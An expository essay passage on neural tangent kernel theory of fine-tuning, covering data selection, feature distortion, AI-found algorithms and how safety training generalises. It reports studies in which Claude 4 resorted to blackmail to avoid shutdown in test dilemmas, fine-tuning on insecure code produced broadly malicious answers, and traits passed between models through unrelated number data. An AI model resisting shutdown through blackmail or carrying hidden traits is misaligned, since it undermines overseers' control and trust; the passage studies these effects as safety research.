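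*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel of a pretrained transformer remains stable if the network is wide enough. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this kernel while using LoRA to fine-tune two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Qwen3, to judge the sentiment of financial texts. Its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already has.

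A cosine of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because changes in the kernel's overall size don't affect it and changes in the kernel's weak directions barely do. Suppose a kernel has strength 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. If fine-tuning removed the second direction, the cosine would still be 0.995. Predictions for familiar inputs might hardly change, but predictions for an unfamiliar input could depend on the direction that was removed.

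Wang and colleagues used the kernel to select training data. Good training examples are scarce in fields such as medicine and law, so they searched a general collection of 1.8 million worked answers for useful additions. They first kept answers whose internal representations resembled those of about 1,000 examples from the field. They then ranked these answers by the average dot product between their gradients and those of the field's examples, and kept the top 9,000. Fine-tuning on the combined data raised Llama 3's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points from the field's examples alone. For Qwen3, the gains were 5.1 and 0.9 points.

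Part of this gain comes from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped. But the method also beat random selection, so gradient similarity measured beforehand helps predict which examples will be useful. The kernel view supports this prediction even if the training isn't exactly linear. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also accepts the evidence that language models fine-tune in a nearly linear regime, but argues that other aspects of deep learning need a theory that goes beyond linearisation.

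### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can lose part of the benefit of having the right pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which retrains only the last layer. Full fine-tuning did better on in-distribution inputs but could do worse under a large distribution shift.

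A model with three weights can reproduce the problem. Let $f(x) = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ define a feature and $v$ is the last layer. Suppose pretraining has produced the right feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the true rule for the new task is $2(x_1 + x_2)$. We start $v$ at zero and train on the single input $(1, 0)$ with label 2.

| What we train | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
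|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All weights | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Last layer first, then all weights | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Under full fine-tuning, both $b_1$ and $v$ change to fit the label, but $b_2$ does not change because the training input has $x_2 = 0$. The last layer is then fitted to the altered $b_1$ and is too small for inputs that rely on $b_2$. Kumar and colleagues describe the same mechanism in general terms, with training updating the features of ID inputs while the features of OOD inputs change less. Their remedy, in the third row of the table, is to fit the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network. Once the last layer is right, fine-tuning changes the features little or not at all. In their experiments, this order improved accuracy on both ID and OOD inputs.

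In this example, the error comes from the change in the kernel during fine-tuning. At the start, when $v = 0$, the tangent kernel is $(x_1+x_2)(x_1'+x_2')$, and regression with that kernel correctly predicts 2 at (0, 1). Feature learning helped the networks in the fourth section because they began with poor features. If the pretrained feature were wrong for the new task, linear probing would fail instead. For example, if (1, 0) is labelled 2 and (0, 1) is labelled 1, linear probing learns $v = 1.5$ and gets both wrong, while full fine-tuning can fit both.

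Later work has studied when freezing pretrained features helps. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses networks that learn a kernel on one task and keep it fixed for the next, and finds in a simplified linear model that learning features on the first task helps with the second under fairly broad conditions. A penalty like that of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues would also limit distortion of the pretrained features. The last layer would still need a good starting point, because the penalty would hold a randomly initialised layer near its random values.

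### A proof that was not in the training data

In 2026 AI models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, which are the problems they should do worst on if networks only interpolate. One case with an unusually full public record involves two problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network with $n$ points, which takes about $n^3$ steps. After decades of attempts had brought only tiny gains, computer scientists hypothesized that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

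*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. The hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponents, even one this small. The practical saving is negligible, since for a billion numbers the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

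Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases, then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result, and a model later checked the main theorems in the proof language Lean.

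Known reductions turn both problems into multiplying an $N \times D$ matrix by a $D \times N$ matrix, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$ and only some entries of the product are needed. With $N = 10^{18}$ and $D = 10$, about $3 \times 10^{35}$ of the $10^{36}$ entries might be needed. Computing these one at a time takes about $3 \times 10^{36}$ operations, and just writing down the full product takes $10^{36}$. The new algorithm needs about $0.9 \times 10^{36}$, again ignoring constants. It modifies Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which uses an algebraic identity of Arnold Schönhage, by leaving out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

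This success contradicts the claim that networks only interpolate, if interpolating means estimating an answer from the answers to similar questions. Researchers had mostly considered these problems hard, so a model that repeated the prevailing view would have answered that a faster algorithm was unlikely. The approach was also not an obvious next step for an expert. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to adapt other matrix identities in a similar way, without success.

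The new proof could still be called interpolation. Coppersmith's algorithm, Schönhage's identity and the reductions were already in print, and skipping unnecessary work is a familiar way to speed up an algorithm. In a suitable feature space, the proof might lie close to known ones. But human mathematicians also build proofs from known parts, and if "between known examples" covers a combination that specialists had missed for decades, the claim that models only interpolate no longer sets a limit that anyone could state in advance.

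This result is not an isolated accident. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that a single OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 problems in October 2026 and produced 722 manuscripts, mostly from one standard prompt and averaging three hours of computing per solution. In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that some problems require trying nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, and the researchers who proposed it are helping to organise an independent review of both claims. The computer scientist Ryan Williams had long doubted the hypothesis in public, so the published record did contain some dissent in this case.

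### What reasoning, search and checking add

Domingos's theorem describes the scores that a language model assigns to possible next tokens in one forward pass, a single run of the input through its layers. To write a proof, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again, millions of times if necessary. We can infer little from the kernel form of each pass about what the model can produce over many passes.

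A model can solve an unfamiliar problem by breaking it into familiar steps, as in long addition. Each column has ten possible digits from each number and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. A model that has learned all 200 can add two 50-digit numbers by working from right to left, although there are about $10^{100}$ such pairs and it has probably never seen the pair it is given. The network of Courtois and colleagues that counted marks two cells at a time generalised for the same reason. The researchers had to build the sequence of steps into that network's architecture, whereas a language model can write its own sequence.

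Errors also accumulate over long chains of steps. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, a chain of 1,000 steps is right only 37% of the time. Search and checking compensate. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success. A checker such as Lean can then pick out a valid proof, however unreliable the model that wrote it and however little the problem resembled the training data. In OpenAI's release, the three manuscripts later withdrawn came from a group without Lean proofs.

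Search alone can't explain the mathematical results, however. With ten plausible options at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences, far too many to try blindly, so the individual forward passes must supply good guesses even when the problem is unsolved. The results are therefore evidence that learned features remain useful well beyond known solutions. They are much weaker evidence that any one answer is trustworthy, because people see only the attempts that passed checking. And many of the things we want from a model can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof; for example, no program can certify that a model will act honestly in situations that nobody has tested.

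### Does training in good behaviour carry over?

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude 4, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it could prevent this by blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of additional training for Claude Sonnet 4. One used near-copies of the test, in which an AI with a strong goal declined an unethical way to achieve it. In another, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The table shows the model's average rate of misbehavior across three tests.

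| Additional training data | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, bad responses removed | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with responses that discuss the ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

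Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the best near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. On a separate automated audit covering other kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on near-copies had brought no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model that had also trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

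The more distant data worked better, so closeness to the test doesn't explain these results. The content of the responses seems to matter more. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without that step, the advice data did no better than the plain near-copies. The near and distant data therefore differed in more than distance, because the best advice had also been edited more carefully.

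Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they can't fully explain why these methods work.

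Kutasov and colleagues report no gradient measurements, so a kernel account of these results can only redescribe what happened. In linearised fine-tuning, a training example changes the response to a new prompt in proportion to the similarity of their gradients and to the size of the error on the example. Advice and dilemmas may have similar gradients because both draw on the same ethical concepts. The plain near-copies may have had little effect because the model had written those responses itself and already assigned them high probability, which left little error to correct. Explaining the results would require computing the gradient similarities before training, as Wang and colleagues did for medical and legal data, and predicting which dataset would carry over.

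### Narrow training with broad effects

Unwanted behaviour can also spread far from the training examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave malicious or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. This broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

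Under the kernel view, such a spread is possible whenever the gradients for insecure code overlap with those for other harmful answers. The security-class dataset contained the same code and differed only in the apparent intention behind it. A kernel can represent that difference if the pretrained model's features do, but the theory gives no reason to expect that they would, so here too the kernel view describes the result more than it explains it.

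It explains considerably more about a finding of Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls, although the data never mentioned them. The trait generally failed to transfer unless teacher and student started from the same base model.

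The proof behind this uses the same dot products as the tangent kernel. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the trait shift the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the output at input $x_i$, the teacher's output there differs from the student's by about $g_i \cdot \Delta$. One small gradient step to imitate the teacher, with squared loss and learning rate $\eta$, moves the student by

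$$\delta = \eta \sum_i (g_i \cdot \Delta)\, g_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \sum_i (g_i \cdot \Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

Because a sum of squares can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher's shift, whatever the inputs are about, and it moves towards it unless every $g_i \cdot \Delta$ is zero. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step can't increase that loss, to first order. The argument no longer works if the two start from different weights, because the gap between their outputs then also reflects the difference between the starts.

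This is an explanation because it predicts when the effect should disappear, and the experiments with different base models match that prediction. It guarantees the direction of the change, but not that the change is large enough to matter. In the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, suppose both weights start at zero and the trait is a shift of 1 in $w_2$. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly on the input (1, 0.1) ends with weights of about 0.099 and 0.0099, so it acquires about 1% of the trait and a larger change in $w_1$ that the teacher never had. The experiments with owls also involved many training steps on sampled text, while the proof covers only one step.

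Researchers have used these ideas in different arguments about AI safety. Cloud and colleagues warn that developers who train one model on another's output can't rely on removing objectionable text. Courtois and colleagues make the more sweeping claim that gradient descent can only interpolate, which, if true, would make safety training unreliable in any new situation. The Alignment Forum post on NTK models supports the reply that a fixed kernel leaves out feature learning.

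That objection is weaker for fine-tuning if the kernel is as stable as Wang and colleagues report. But a stable kernel would not make fine-tuning safe. If fine-tuning mostly amplifies features from pretraining, the results of Betley and colleagues suggest that those features include ones for broadly harmful behaviour, and that a narrow set of examples can be enough to strengthen them.
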